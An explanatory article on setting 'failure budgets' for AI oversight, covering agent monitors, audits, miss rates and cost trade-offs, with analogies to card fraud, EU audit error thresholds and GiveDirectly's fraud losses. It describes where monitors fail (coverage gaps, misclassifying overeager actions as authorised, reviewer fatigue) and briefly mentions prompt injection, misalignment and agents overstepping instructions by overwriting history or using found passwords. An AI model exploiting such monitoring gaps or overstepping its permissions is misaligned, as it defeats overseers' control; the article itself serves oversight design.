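# Tolerable failure budgets for AI oversight and how to set them

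## What is a failure budget for AI oversight?

A failure budget for AI oversight is a limit on how much undetected misbehavior of a given kind an overseer will tolerate from AI systems over a stated period. The overseer, who may be the systems' developer, a business that uses them or a regulator, sets the limit in advance and says what evidence would show that the systems have stayed within it. A hospital group might, for instance, accept five undetected scheduling errors a month from an AI assistant but no undetected disclosures of patient records.

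The idea resembles older ones, such as the error budgets software operators use to limit downtime, and the phrase has begun to appear in work on AI. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper on measurement failures that go unnoticed in AI systems, assigns a failure budget to each use of a model. It argues that legal, compliance and product staff should agree on the budget with engineers before anyone picks the model. Somebody has to decide how much checking is enough, and that decision also determines how many failures get through.

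### AI agents and how people oversee them

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions as well as producing text. It receives a goal, chooses a step, carries it out with a software tool, reads the result and chooses again, sometimes for hours unwatched. Most published statistics on oversight concern coding agents, which OpenAI describes as able to review code repositories, run commands and work with development tools on their own. Each command, web request or file read counts as one action.

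In late 2026, developers combine permission limits, automated monitors and human audits. Permission limits determine what an agent may touch without asking. Developers usually set them with a sandbox, a closed-off area of a computer in which the agent can work freely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes graded limits for the company's coding agent. The agent can freely use tools that only read or search. It can also freely make edits inside the project folder, because people can review those later through version control. A monitor checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder before they run.

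A monitor is an automated system, now often an AI model itself, that scores an agent's actions and flags suspicious ones. Some work in real time and can block an action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of one at OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 needed to leave the sandbox and went to an AI reviewer, which refused 7. After four of those refusals the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

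Other monitors review sessions after they end. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported on a system that examines the tool use and model reasoning in OpenAI's internal coding sessions and sends suspicious cases to people. By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed a longer chain: probes that read a model's internal activity, then an AI reviewer, investigating agents, and finally human responders.

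An audit is a closer and costlier check of a selected action, usually by a person. People are too slow and expensive to audit more than a small fraction of what agents do. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally.

### Why no check catches everything

Some actions never reach a monitor. The evaluation group METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI also warns users that its automatic reviewer evaluates only requests to cross a boundary, so it offers no protection against harm inside the sandbox. monika_j and Hobbhahn therefore separate a developer's claim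 that monitors run everywhere from the claim that they would notice misbehavior where they do run, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

A monitor that sees an action may still lack the facts to judge it. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent auditing, starts from the observation that an auditor has only the evidence in the agent's record. A low score can therefore result from an incomplete record as easily as from a poor method. Harm can also build up over many steps that are each acceptable alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) raises this problem for models that work for long stretches. OpenAI paused internal access to one such model after it failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught.

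A monitor can also misjudge an action. Anthropic tested its monitor on 52 real cases in which the coding agent had overstepped its instructions, and the monitor missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

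Dangerous actions can still get through when a person has to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's requests during a coding session. Partway through, the research firm running the study replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while the automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

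The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so developers are probably more careful with their own code than the figure suggests, although Claude Code's real users approve 97% of requests. The figure also doesn't apply to a trained auditor with time to study one flagged case. Still, it makes it hard to assume that a human in the loop brings the miss rate close to zero. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly discusses where the company's fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing each fall short.

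### Mistakes, misuse and misalignment

Harmful actions differ in origin, and the origin affects how far anyone can trust a measured detection rate.

In an honest mistake, the agent tries to do what the user wants and gets it wrong. Anthropic's log of such incidents includes one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a remote server, and another in which an agent tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic distinguishes misunderstanding, such as taking a shared resource for a disposable one, from overeagerness, such as using a password the agent happened to find because it would get the job done. Both count as mistakes here because the agent has no aim of its own.

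In misuse, a person supplies the bad intent, for example by asking an agent to help break into someone else's network. Prompt injection is closely related because the bad intent still comes from a person, but that person is an outsider and the user is the victim. The outsider plants instructions in a web page or file, and the agent reads them and does the attacker's task instead of the user's.

Misalignment means that the agent pursues aims its developer did not intend. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. By November monika_j and Hobbhahn could point to several "rogue agent" incidents that year, although such an incident does not by itself show what the agent's aims were. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats misuse and misalignment as separate risks to guard against once a model is in public use.

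Mistakes happen regardless of the monitor, but a hostile user or a misaligned agent may act where checking is weakest. A detection rate that engineers measured on mistakes can then be far too optimistic. Failures are still counted the same way in all three cases. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) scores monitors on whether they notice the agent doing something dangerous, wherever the danger began. It treats AI control, research that assumes the agent itself is the adversary, as a special case.

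### Counting the failures that get through

Four rates do most of the work:

- The base rate is the share of all actions that are in fact harmful, before any checking.
- The detection rate is the share of harmful actions that checking catches.
- The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that checking fails to catch, or one minus the detection rate. Engineers also call it the false-negative rate.
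- The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that a monitor wrongly flags.

The number of failures that nobody notices follows directly:

**undetected failures = actions × base rate × miss rate**

The miss rate in this formula covers the whole chain of checks. If a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and a later filter throws out half of those flags, the detection rate is 45%. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, criticizes how companies report on this. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (records that testers wrote to contain harmful behavior) but not how many of those records reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees flagged independently, but this is weak evidence of a low miss rate if employees notice only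 the obvious cases.

In a hypothetical deployment, agents perform 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. A monitor catches 80% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. People review every flagged action, at $5 per review, and always judge it correctly.

| Quantity | Calculation | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 | 100 |
| Harmful actions flagged | 100 × 80% | 80 |
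| Harmless actions flagged | 999,900 × 1% | 9,999 |
| Reviews | 80 + 9,999 | 10,079 |
| Cost of review | 10,079 × $5 | about $50,400 |
| Undetected failures | 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 20% | 20 |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is a real failure, and each failure caught costs about $630. Both figures are mostly due to the low base rate of failures rather than a bad monitor. On a test set in which half the actions were harmful, about 99 in 100 of the same monitor's flags would be correct. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* gives this as a reason to distrust benchmark scores that depend on the share of correct flags, because benchmarks contain far more misbehavior than any real deployment does.

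Nobody knows the true base rate for deployed agents, but the invented rate is not outlandish. Tarre reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of agent runs in five months and received about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. That comes to at most about one run in 10,000. The comparison is loose, because a run contains many actions and alerts include only what the monitor noticed.

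The example also optimistically assumes that reviewers never err and that the monitor sees every action. If the monitor saw only 75% to 94% of actions, the range METR estimated for OpenAI, and harmful actions were equally common among those it saw and those it missed, undetected failures would rise from 20 a day to between 25 and 40.

### Limits on harm and limits on cost

An audit budget limits the money, staff time or share of actions available for checking, whereas a failure budget limits harm. The invented deployment has an audit budget of about $50,400 a day, enough to review roughly 1% of all actions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes 2024 control experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues in which people could review only 2% of the agent's runs. Almost everything a monitor flags in ordinary use is harmless, so a cap on reviews works in practice as a cap on the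 false-alarm rate. Operators generally start from the number of reviews their budget allows and set the monitor's threshold to match.

For a given monitor and way of using it, the audit budget largely determines how many failures get through. Suppose the company hires enough people for only 5,000 reviews a day, and they choose which flags to review at random. They see about half the flags, catch about 40 harmful actions and miss the other 60. By hiring that many reviewers, the company has agreed to tolerate 60 failures a day, even if nobody there has ever discussed that number. With no monitor and no reviewers, it would tolerate all 100. Every regime with limited checking has an implicit failure budget, and the only real choice is whether to work it out and write it down.

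Design choices have the same effect as staffing. Anthropic built its monitor in two stages. The fast first stage, used alone, wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecked whatever the first had flagged, cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic said that whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. In its view, the monitor is a large improvement for people who had been running the agent with no checks, arguably worse for those who reviewed each action carefully, and no substitute for human review on high-stakes infrastructure. This is close to a failure budget because it includes a miss rate and a scope, but it lacks a period and a limit that would force a change if the agent exceeded it.

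A percentage limit can mislead if it is given without the volume of actions and the severity of failures. *Evaluation Blindness* proposes an undetected failure rate of 0.1% for uses that European law classes as high-risk. In the invented deployment, that rate would allow 1,000 undetected failures a day if every action counted as one request and every failure had equal weight. Even with its monitor switched off, the company would have only a tenth of that number. But the paper weights failures by severity, which makes the limit stricter for serious harm, so the weights matter at least as much as the 0.1%.

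The 20 missed failures a day come to 7,300 a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how severe they are, which the formula doesn't measure. Anthropic grades the harm from its coding agent on a scale from 0 to 10, where overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Most firms would accept losing 20 scratch files a day to save the cost of further checks. But a single leak that scores 10 could cost more than years of auditing, and some failures cause catastrophic harm that nobody can undo or compensate for.

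## Why tolerate failures that more checking would prevent?

More checking means spending more on reviewers' wages, and it also slows down or turns away people who have done nothing wrong. Beyond some point, the harm to those people outweighs the failures that the extra checking prevents.

### Fraud as a business expense

Shops that take card payments face this choice. Patrick McKenzie's *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* explains that when a thief in the United States buys something with a stolen card number, the bank refunds the cardholder and claims the money from the shop's payment processor, which claims it from the shop. Such fraud costs roughly $10 billion to $20 billion a year worldwide, and most shops absorb their share as a business expense, like rent.

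A shop could cut fraud at any time by demanding a billing address, abolishing guest checkouts or telephoning every new buyer. But honest buyers have to put up with the same measures, and some of them leave. Removing fields from an order form almost always raises the share of visitors who buy. If a shop vetted sneaker buyers as thoroughly as firms vet their accountants, it would prevent almost all fraud but also lose almost all its sales.

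How much fraud a shop should accept depends on its profit margin. Suppose the margin is a share *m* of the price, and an order has a probability *p* of being fraudulent. An honest order earns *m*. A fraudulent one loses the cost of the goods, which is 1 − *m*. The average gain from accepting the order is

**(1 − p) × m − p × (1 − m) = m − p**

so the shop should accept any order whose probability of fraud is below its margin. A game company with a 90% margin gains on average even from an order that is 80% likely to be fraudulent, because a stolen copy costs it so little. A console seller with a 10% margin should refuse anything riskier than 10%. The formula leaves out the fees and penalties that card networks charge for fraud, but it fits the pattern McKenzie describes. Sellers of software and streaming tolerate a great deal of fraud, while sellers of expensive hardware may hold a first order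 until someone has spoken to the buyer.

More checking in AI oversight can also block or delay more harmless actions. When Anthropic added the second stage to its coding monitor, it accepted that the monitor would miss more harmful actions in return for blocking far fewer harmless ones.

### The last dollar of checking

The general rule is to add checks until the last dollar of checking prevents one dollar of harm. Let *C* be the spending on checks, including the burden on honest users, and *H(C)* the expected harm that still gets through. The overseer wants the lowest total, *C + H(C)*. Overseers usually catch the easiest failures first, so *H* falls steeply at the start and then levels off. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

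**1 + H′(C) = 0, or H′(C) = −1**

Before that point, another dollar of checking prevents more than a dollar of harm. After it, another dollar prevents less.

In the invented deployment, 100 of the 1,000,000 actions each day are harmful. Suppose each undetected failure costs $5,000 and each review costs $5. The company can catch more failures by making its monitor more sensitive, but this also raises more false alarms.

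| Failures caught per day | False-alarm rate | Cost of reviews | Cost per extra failure caught | Harm from missed failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no monitor | $0 | – | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 50 | 0.1% | $5,000 | $100 | $250,000 | $255,000 |
| 80 | 1% | $50,000 | $1,500 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| 90 | 3% | $150,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| 95 | 10% | $500,000 | $70,000 | $25,000 | $525,000 |
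| 100 | people review everything | $5,000,000 | $900,000 | $0 | $5,000,000 |

The total cost of checking and harm is lowest when the company catches 80 failures and tolerates 20. Catching each of the next ten would cost $10,000 and prevent $5,000 of harm.

How many failures the company should catch depends on the cost of a failure and the cost of a review. At $50,000 per failure it should catch 90, and at $1,000 it should stop at 50. If reviews cost $1 instead of $5, going from 80 to 90 would cost only $2,000 per extra failure caught and would be worth doing, so an overseer should tighten a failure budget when checking gets cheaper.

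The table also shows why comparing total costs and benefits can mislead. Catching 90 failures costs the company $150,000 and prevents $450,000 of harm. The first 80 catches cost $50,000 and prevent $400,000 of that harm, while the last ten cost $100,000 and prevent only $50,000. The totals can show whether the checks are better than no checks, but even when they are, the company may be spending far too much on them.

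None of this means that current levels of failure are about right. McKenzie's podcast Complex Systems has an episode about health-care fraud against the US government, *Picking Uncle Sam's pockets*. The episode's notes repeat that the optimal amount of fraud is not zero, but add that fairly routine work could perhaps still stop tens of billions of dollars of it.

### How the European Commission computed a tolerable error rate

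A shop can find its optimal level of failure by trial and error, but a public body has to justify the level it chooses in advance. The European Union made the fullest official attempt to do so.

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, checks a sample of payments every year and estimates what share of spending broke the rules. If the estimate exceeds 2%, the Court gives a qualified or adverse opinion. Most of these errors, which include ineligible costs, missing documents and breaches of tendering rules, are not fraud, and for 2024 the Court referred only 19 suspected frauds to the EU's anti-fraud office, according to The Brussels Times' *Annual audit of errors in EU spending starts discharge procedure*.

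The European Commission's *Towards a common understanding of the concept of tolerable risk of error* (2008) recounts that the Court took the 2% threshold from standards for private-sector financial audits, since no comparable international standard existed and no politician had proposed another figure. The threshold was not based on weighing costs against benefits. For 2007 the Court found too much error in policy areas that made up 54% of the budget. The Commission, which manages the budget, answered that 2% was the wrong target for some of them. The Court itself had written in 2004 that the tolerable level would probably vary with the cost of controls and the inherent risk.

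The Commission defined tolerable risk as the undetected error that remains after cost-effective controls. It worked out an example for the European Regional Development Fund, which helps to pay for local projects across the EU. A staff paper by the European Commission gives the details:

1. Staff took the fund's payments for 2006 and doubled them to include the share that national governments pay. This gave €29.65 billion of spending.
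2. The Court had found an error rate of at least 12% in this family of funds. Staff examined each error and judged whether better guidance or training could have prevented it at little cost. Without those errors the rate was 8.6%, or €2,550 million. Existing controls cost €215 million.
3. Staff estimated that the fund had 350,000 open projects. Visiting every one each year would bring the cost of controls to about €2,250 million, which implies roughly €6,000 per visit. They assumed that no error would then remain.
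4. They drew a straight line between the current position and the point of full checking, then replaced it with a logarithmic curve that falls quickly and flattens out.
5. They looked for the point on the curve where one more euro of controls would find exactly one more euro of error. It lay at a cost of €996 million and an error rate of about 4%.

Cutting the error rate to 2% would have cost €1,695 million, almost eight times the existing spending. But 4% was also far below the existing rate, so following the model would have meant nearly five times as much checking. The Commission balked at the cost to national governments and suggested a medium-term target of around 5%.

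### How much the answer depends on the curve

Staff had data only for the current point on the curve. They estimated the other end and chose the shape in between. If the curve were a straight line, every extra euro spent on checking would find about €1.25 of error, from the first project to the last, and the right policy would be to check everything and tolerate no error. The 4% therefore comes from the bend they chose.

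The bend is reasonable, since inspectors can start with the riskiest projects, but its exact form is a guess. The Commission's fitted curve passes only near its two points. A logarithmic curve that passes exactly through both reaches the balance at about €1,090 million and an error rate of 2.7%.

Comparing totals also leads to a different decision here than comparing margins. Checking every project would cost €2,035 million more than the existing controls and remove €2,550 million of error, a net gain of €515 million, so a minister who compared only those totals would approve it. Stopping at 4% would gain more, about €583 million, because the remaining checks would cost €1,254 million and find €1,186 million of error.

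If full checking removes all error, the difference between the two policies is only €68 million, or 0.2% of the fund's spending, and a small omitted benefit of checking could be enough to reverse the Commission's conclusion. In a more elaborate version of the model in the staff paper, full checking leaves €350 million of error, which would widen the gap to roughly €420 million.

Staff also varied the two inputs they trusted least. With 250,000 open projects instead of 350,000, the tolerable rate fell to 2%. With 450,000 projects and national control costs twice as high, it rose to 7%. The more elaborate version gave 3.4% to 5%, but it used the same data. The Commission called its method reasonably reliable, yet the lowest result equals the 2% threshold it was arguing against. That result came from assuming fewer open projects, a number that member states did not have to report.

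A second example, on payments to farmers for environmental work, led to nearly the opposite conclusion. Controls there already cost about €360 million, or 13% of spending, and the error rate was about 4%. The model put the best balance at €80 million in control costs and an 8% error rate, so governments were checking too much. Visiting another 1% of farmers would have recovered about a tenth of what the visits cost. The Commission proposed a tolerable level of around 5% in both examples, although the calculations had given 4% and 8%, which suggests that politics influenced the figure at least as much as the model did.

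### What the model left out

The model assumes that inspectors find and correct every error in a project they visit. In practice they miss some, and the Commission acknowledged that the assumption made its tolerable rate too low. If each additional check found only 80% of the error, the optimum on the Commission's curve would move to about €800 million of controls and an error rate of roughly 5.5%. The invented AI deployment has the same flaw, because its reviewers never make mistakes. When reviewers miss failures, each review is worth less, so the optimal number of reviews falls and the number of tolerated failures rises.

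Deterrence, by contrast, would lower the tolerable rate. People who expect a visit may claim more carefully, so a check can prevent errors in projects that nobody inspects. The Commission left deterrence out because it is hard to measure. The European Court of Auditors has since reported that the expected deterrent effect of one EU tool, withdrawing money from national programmes with irregular spending, cannot be demonstrated. The Commission also left out the savings from inspecting the riskiest projects first and from checking several projects in one trip, which would lower the tolerable rate too. The Commission suggested that the upward and downward errors in its estimate might cancel out, but gave no evidence that they were of similar size.

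The model also treats a euro of error as a euro of harm, which can overstate the harm. A town that broke a tendering rule may still have built a useful road. If the Commission recovers the money, the EU gains what the town loses, but the inspector's working day can't be recovered. For AI agents, the model may instead understate the harm, because a deleted database is a real loss and catching the deletion afterwards doesn't always bring the data back.

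The Commission also did not count the burden on the people it checked, which is central to McKenzie's argument. In its later study of research grants, *Developing the tolerable risk of error concept* (2010), it again left out the grant holders' own costs because collecting them would have taken too much time, though it did warn that heavier controls make people less likely to apply. It also found that extra checks would not remove errors worth more than 1% of spending, which is over half of the 2% allowance. Some of these errors came from disagreements with the Court over what the rules meant, and others from cases where the Commission thought controls impossible or too expensive.

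### What Parliament and the Council did with the idea

The European Commission's *More or less controls?* (2010) proposed a tolerable error rate between 2% and 5% for rural development and for research, energy and transport as a group. A result near the middle of the range would be acceptable, and a higher one would trigger more controls.

In research, energy and transport, the error rate was 3% and controls cost €267 million a year. The Commission estimated that reaching 2% would cost another €90 million to €150 million and recover at most €72 million. It also estimated that letting the rate rise to 3.5% would save €8 million in controls and lose €1.5 million in recoveries.

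Those two estimates count different things. When the Commission considered cutting the rate by half a percentage point, it valued the improvement at €36 million, assuming it would recover all the money. When it considered letting the rate rise by half a point, it counted only the €1.5 million that audits would otherwise have recovered, although the extra improper payments would again have come to about €36 million. Measured that way, relaxing controls will nearly always look profitable. An AI company would make the same mistake if it counted only the failures its reviewers would have caught and fixed, and ignored the harm from the others.

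The Commission also wanted to write the idea into the EU's Financial Regulation, so that Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, would set a limit for each policy area. The Council had said in 2005 that it should agree with Parliament on the risks to tolerate, and in 2009 Parliament had asked the Commission to develop its proposal.

Parliament then changed its mind. In its *2009 discharge* (2011), the annual verdict on the Commission's handling of the budget, the European Parliament accepted that some error would always exist and that eliminating it would be extremely expensive. But it objected that the Commission was using tolerable risk to decide afterwards how much irregular spending was acceptable, and it insisted on zero tolerance for mismanagement and fraud. That October, two committees of the European Parliament (2011) removed the tolerable risk of error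 from the draft regulation's preamble, along with the statement that institutions should be able to move away from 2%, and substituted a sentence about "a management tool showing the risk of error".

In June 2012 a note from the Council of the EU (2012) listed even the need to estimate the risk of error for each country and fund as still controversial in its talks with Parliament. A European Parliament summary of the reform describes a much weaker duty for officials to consider the expected risk of error and the costs and benefits of controls when they prepare legislation. Parliament and the Council never set a tolerable rate for any policy area.

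The European Parliament's *Integrated internal control framework* (2013), a resolution passed by 309 votes to 264, still called on the EU institutions to assess whether 2% was appropriate and attainable everywhere.

The Court still applies the 2% limit. Its estimate of the overall error rate fell from 5.6% for 2023 to 3.6% for 2024, according to European Interest's *Commission pledges more alignment with auditors on EU budget checks*. The estimate then rose to 3.8% for 2025, according to Apelblat's *The devil in the details* (2026), and the Court gave an adverse opinion on spending for the seventh year running. An error rate of 3.8% on the €130.8 billion that the Court audited is about €5 billion. The rate for cohesion policy, which includes the regional fund, was 6.6%, above even the 5% limit that the Commission suggested in 2008.

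The EU therefore exceeds its official limit every year and in practice tolerates a higher error rate that nobody has voted for. Parliament had continued to approve the Commission's accounts in earlier years when some areas were over 2%. Because the EU refused to name a tolerable rate, the number of inspectors the Commission and national governments chose to pay for determined how much error it tolerated, and the error rate stayed above the threshold.

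### What the argument assumes

The marginal rule works only when harms can be added up. Improper payments are easy to add because they are all in euros. A leaked medical record and a broken software build can't be added until someone puts a price on each, and some harms may have no defensible price.

Each loss must also be small compared with the total. In 2006 the average open project in the regional fund accounted for about €85,000 out of €29.65 billion, so no single bad project could endanger the fund. With hundreds of thousands of small cases, the year's actual loss will be close to the average, provided the errors are largely independent. An AI agent that can delete a company's backups poses a different kind of risk. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $5 billion has the same average cost as a certain loss of $5,000, but a firm that would go bankrupt from the larger loss can't treat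 them as equal.

Finally, whoever sets the level of checking has to bear the loss. A shop that skips a fraud check usually pays for the stolen sneakers itself, so it has good reason to choose that level carefully. Parliament objected partly because the Commission was asking for a more lenient standard for its own work. The Commission had conceded in 2008 that, as the body under audit, it could not set the level itself.

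McKenzie sees the same danger in identity theft, where firms can "spend other people's risk budgets" for their own benefit, and considers it a good case for regulation. Suppose the invented AI company pays only $1,000 of the $5,000 that each failure costs, and its customers and other outsiders pay the rest. The company then minimizes its own costs by catching 50 failures a day instead of 80. This saves it about $15,000 a day but raises the outsiders' daily losses from $80,000 to $200,000.

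## What has aid delivery learned from setting fraud targets?

The EU never agreed on a tolerable error rate, but at least one aid charity, GiveDirectly, has set its own limit and published its results. The US-based charity sends cash to people in poverty, mostly in Africa, through mobile phone accounts. Like a company that runs AI agents, it relies on many actions that its managers never see, and outsiders bear much of the harm when a check fails.

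### A limit of half a percent

GiveDirectly aims to lose less than 0.5% of the money it delivers each year to fraud. GiveDirectly's *$241,633 was lost to fraud this year* (2021) explains that the charity couldn't find a comparable organization's losses to use as a benchmark, so it set its own target. Its recorded losses had been less than half that target in every year since it began tracking them. The target therefore worked more like an alarm for an unusually bad year. GiveDirectly didn't set it by weighing the cost of checks against the harm they prevent, as the marginal rule requires.

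GiveDirectly's definition of fraud covers theft, bribes, payments to imposters (people who enroll although they aren't eligible), and money taken from recipients after the payment arrives. Many organizations don't count losses after payment, according to GiveDirectly's *2025 Risk & Ethics Report* (2026). The charity thinks its wider definition gives it a reason to run safer programs.

| Year | Money delivered | Known losses | Known loss rate |
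|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (to December 22) | $106.3 million | $241,633 | 0.23% |
| 2022 | $144 million | about $1.6 million | about 1.1% |
| 2023 | – | – | 0.31% |
| 2024 | $126 million | about $240,000 | 0.19% |
| 2025 | $146 million | about $390,000 | 0.27% |

GiveDirectly met its target in four of the five years. Small changes in the rate mean little, because the charity also changed how it finds cases and calculates the rate. It attributed the rise from 0.18% in 2020 to 0.23% in 2021 mainly to better detection, since a new team had searched for unreported cases and found 38. In 2025 it changed how it converts currencies and expected this to raise the recorded rate.

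The 0.5% limit covers only money. For abuse of recipients, GiveDirectly sets no tolerated number and promises to investigate every report linked to its work. In 2024 it stopped about $800,000 from going to 3,288 imposters, more than three times what it lost to fraud that year. It then separated imposters with no claim to the money from eligible residents trying to get their payment early, and tested a milder response to the second group in one country. A single percentage for all these classes of failure would have hidden the differences between them.

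### The auditors and what they found in 2025

Since 2016, GiveDirectly's internal auditors have reported to its chief operating officer, not to the managers whose work they check. In 2021, 80 of its 750 staff worked only on risk, safeguarding and auditing. The auditors used pseudonyms, worked from a secret location and wore no branding. These measures made it harder for enrollment staff to influence them.

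That year 99% of people in GiveDirectly's standard programs received at least one follow-up. In 2025 the charity followed up with 17.3% of its recipients, or about 76,000 people. The two figures cover somewhat different groups, but GiveDirectly describes a deliberate move from routine monitoring toward targeted investigation. With fewer follow-ups, the known loss rate can fall even if thieves take as much as before.

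The auditors opened 22,038 cases in 2025. They confirmed half of the suspected thefts and 29% of the suspected imposters, but only 1.4% of the suspected imposters in Uganda. Investigations rarely pay for themselves. In 2021 the charity recovered about 9% of what recipients had lost, which it acknowledged didn't cover the cost of investigating. It still investigates because it expects this to deter fraud by its staff and partners, and because cases reveal patterns. For example, reports of overcharging in Rwanda led it to tell recipients in advance what fees to expect.

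Two projects in 2025 did much worse than the average. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, GiveDirectly chose and paid displaced people remotely, and lost 2.98% of the money to fraud, about six times its limit. In Malawi, it tried meeting recipients in person once before payment instead of twice. By August, 9.8% of the people it had enrolled but not yet paid were imposters. Extra checks cut this to 0.8%.

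Both projects had removed contact with recipients, and that contact had also served as a check. The Malawi auditors caught the problem while the money was still in the bank, so a very high failure rate did little damage. In Congo the charity has since put a 30-minute delay on payments and added checks on who receives them. It now also assesses the fraud risk of any proposal to reduce contact.

### How a group of staff got past five checks

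GiveDirectly's fraud losses in 2022, its worst year, also began when it removed a check. Recipients normally registered their phone accounts with independent agents. In part of eastern Congo, the charity let its own enrollment staff register the accounts, to spare recipients a long and possibly dangerous journey. GiveDirectly's *Fraud in D.R.C* (2023) reports that some of the staff kept control of the accounts and took the money.

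The charity had five checks that could reveal payments going to the wrong person: a census, registration, an audit before payment, another after it, and a telephone call. But the leaders of the scheme held senior positions and recruited colleagues in every department, including the auditors and the people who handled complaints. Once the same group controlled all the checks, the other four added almost no protection beyond the first. If the five checks had been independent and each had missed one fraud in five, only about one fraud in 3,000 would have got past them all.

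The payments began in late August 2022. In January 2023, newly hired auditors noticed signs of fraud in a different Congolese program that had not yet paid anyone, which led to the exposure of the first scheme. This supports bringing in people with no ties to the existing team at least as well as it supports GiveDirectly's conclusion that its audit system works.

In June 2023 GiveDirectly estimated that staff had stolen around $900,000 from over 1,700 families. When it finished investigating in November, it raised those figures to just under $1.2 million and 1,900 families. Each family should have received $392 at first and then $40 a month, or roughly $570 over the five months, so the 200 additional families explain a little over a third of the increase. The rest presumably comes from other misconduct by staff in Congo, which the November figure also includes.

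The 1.1% total for 2022 dates from June, before the revision. Devex's *GiveDirectly reveals DRC staff stole $900k in mobile cash fraud scheme* gives the same early estimate of the theft. Subtracting that $900,000 from the June total leaves about $700,000 of other losses. Adding these to the November figure would bring the total to about 1.3%, unless that figure already includes some of them. The other losses alone were nearly 0.5%, so GiveDirectly would have been close to its limit even without the Congo scheme.

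In 2021 the charity published its loss rate on December 22. If it had done the same in 2022, it could have reported a rate of about half a percent while the largest fraud in its history was still going on. Its past record gave little warning either. Of its $241,633 in known losses in 2021, only $504 came from cases involving staff or partners. Staff had also registered accounts in an earlier Congolese program, and the charity had found no fraud there.

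The annual percentage also gives little information about who was hurt. The Congo loss was 0.8% of everything GiveDirectly delivered in 2022, but the 1,900 families made up 37% of the 5,191 in their program, and they received none of their first five months of payments.

### Why almost no reported fraud can be bad news

The UK's foreign ministry has reported a far lower fraud rate than GiveDirectly. It detected £2.2 million of fraud in 2020–21, or 0.02% of its £9.9 billion spending, according to *Tackling fraud in UK aid* (2024) by the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI). ICAI, the official watchdog for British aid, did not consider the low rate a good sign.

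The UK's Public Sector Fraud Authority estimates that government loses between 0.5% and 5% of its spending to fraud and error. If the ministry's losses were in that range, they came to between £50 million and £495 million, and it detected at most about 4% of them. The comparison is loose because the estimate includes honest errors and covers all departments. But the ministry could have found all its losses only if its true rate was less than a twentieth of 0.5%.

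The Authority therefore regards near-zero reports as a sign of poor value. Either officials aren't finding the fraud, or their controls are so tight that they damage the service. ICAI's evidence favors the first explanation for the ministry. It found good procedures for preventing fraud and investigating reported cases, but little effort to look for unreported ones.

In 2021 ICAI asked more than 400 aid staff, fraud specialists and partner organizations why so little fraud came to light. Of those who answered, 71% thought it likely that people had no incentive to look for it, and 73% thought it likely that people were afraid to report it or had reasons not to. Anyone could take part, so people with complaints may be overrepresented, and respondents were giving opinions about other people's motives. Still, ICAI describes real reasons to keep quiet. A partner that reports a theft faces extra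 paperwork and often has to cover the loss itself.

GiveDirectly had a similar warning in 2024, when it enrolled and paid 28,657 flood victims in Nigeria and Bangladesh without meeting them. It received two reports of problems, compared with the roughly 170 implied by the rate across all its programs that year (about 6 cases of conflict or abuse per 1,000 recipients). In GiveDirectly's *2024 Risk & Ethics Report* (2025), board member Paul Niehaus called such rates "implausibly low" and a sign of a problem. Most likely the recipients didn't know how to report, or didn't trust the people they would be reporting to.

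The same caution applies to GiveDirectly's own figure. It compares its 0.27% with estimates of 5% for a typical organization and 0.5% to 5% for the UK government. Those estimates include undetected fraud, but GiveDirectly counts only the losses it knows about. The foreign ministry, with 0.02%, would look even better by that comparison. Working out how much fraud the auditors miss takes a separate estimate.

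### The case for zero tolerance

Most aid donors, and possibly all of them, nevertheless profess zero tolerance of corruption. They have several good reasons.

One argument for pursuing every case is deterrence. Norway, for example, generally freezes funding when it suspects corruption, investigates, and demands back any misused money, according to U4's *Zero tolerance of corruption in international aid*. A partner that must repay every missing dollar has good reason to guard them all. If it may lose 0.5% without consequences, it can come to treat that amount as an allowance. A standing rule to pursue every case also makes the threat believable. A donor that weighed each case separately would drop most investigations because they cost more than they recover, and thieves would soon learn this.

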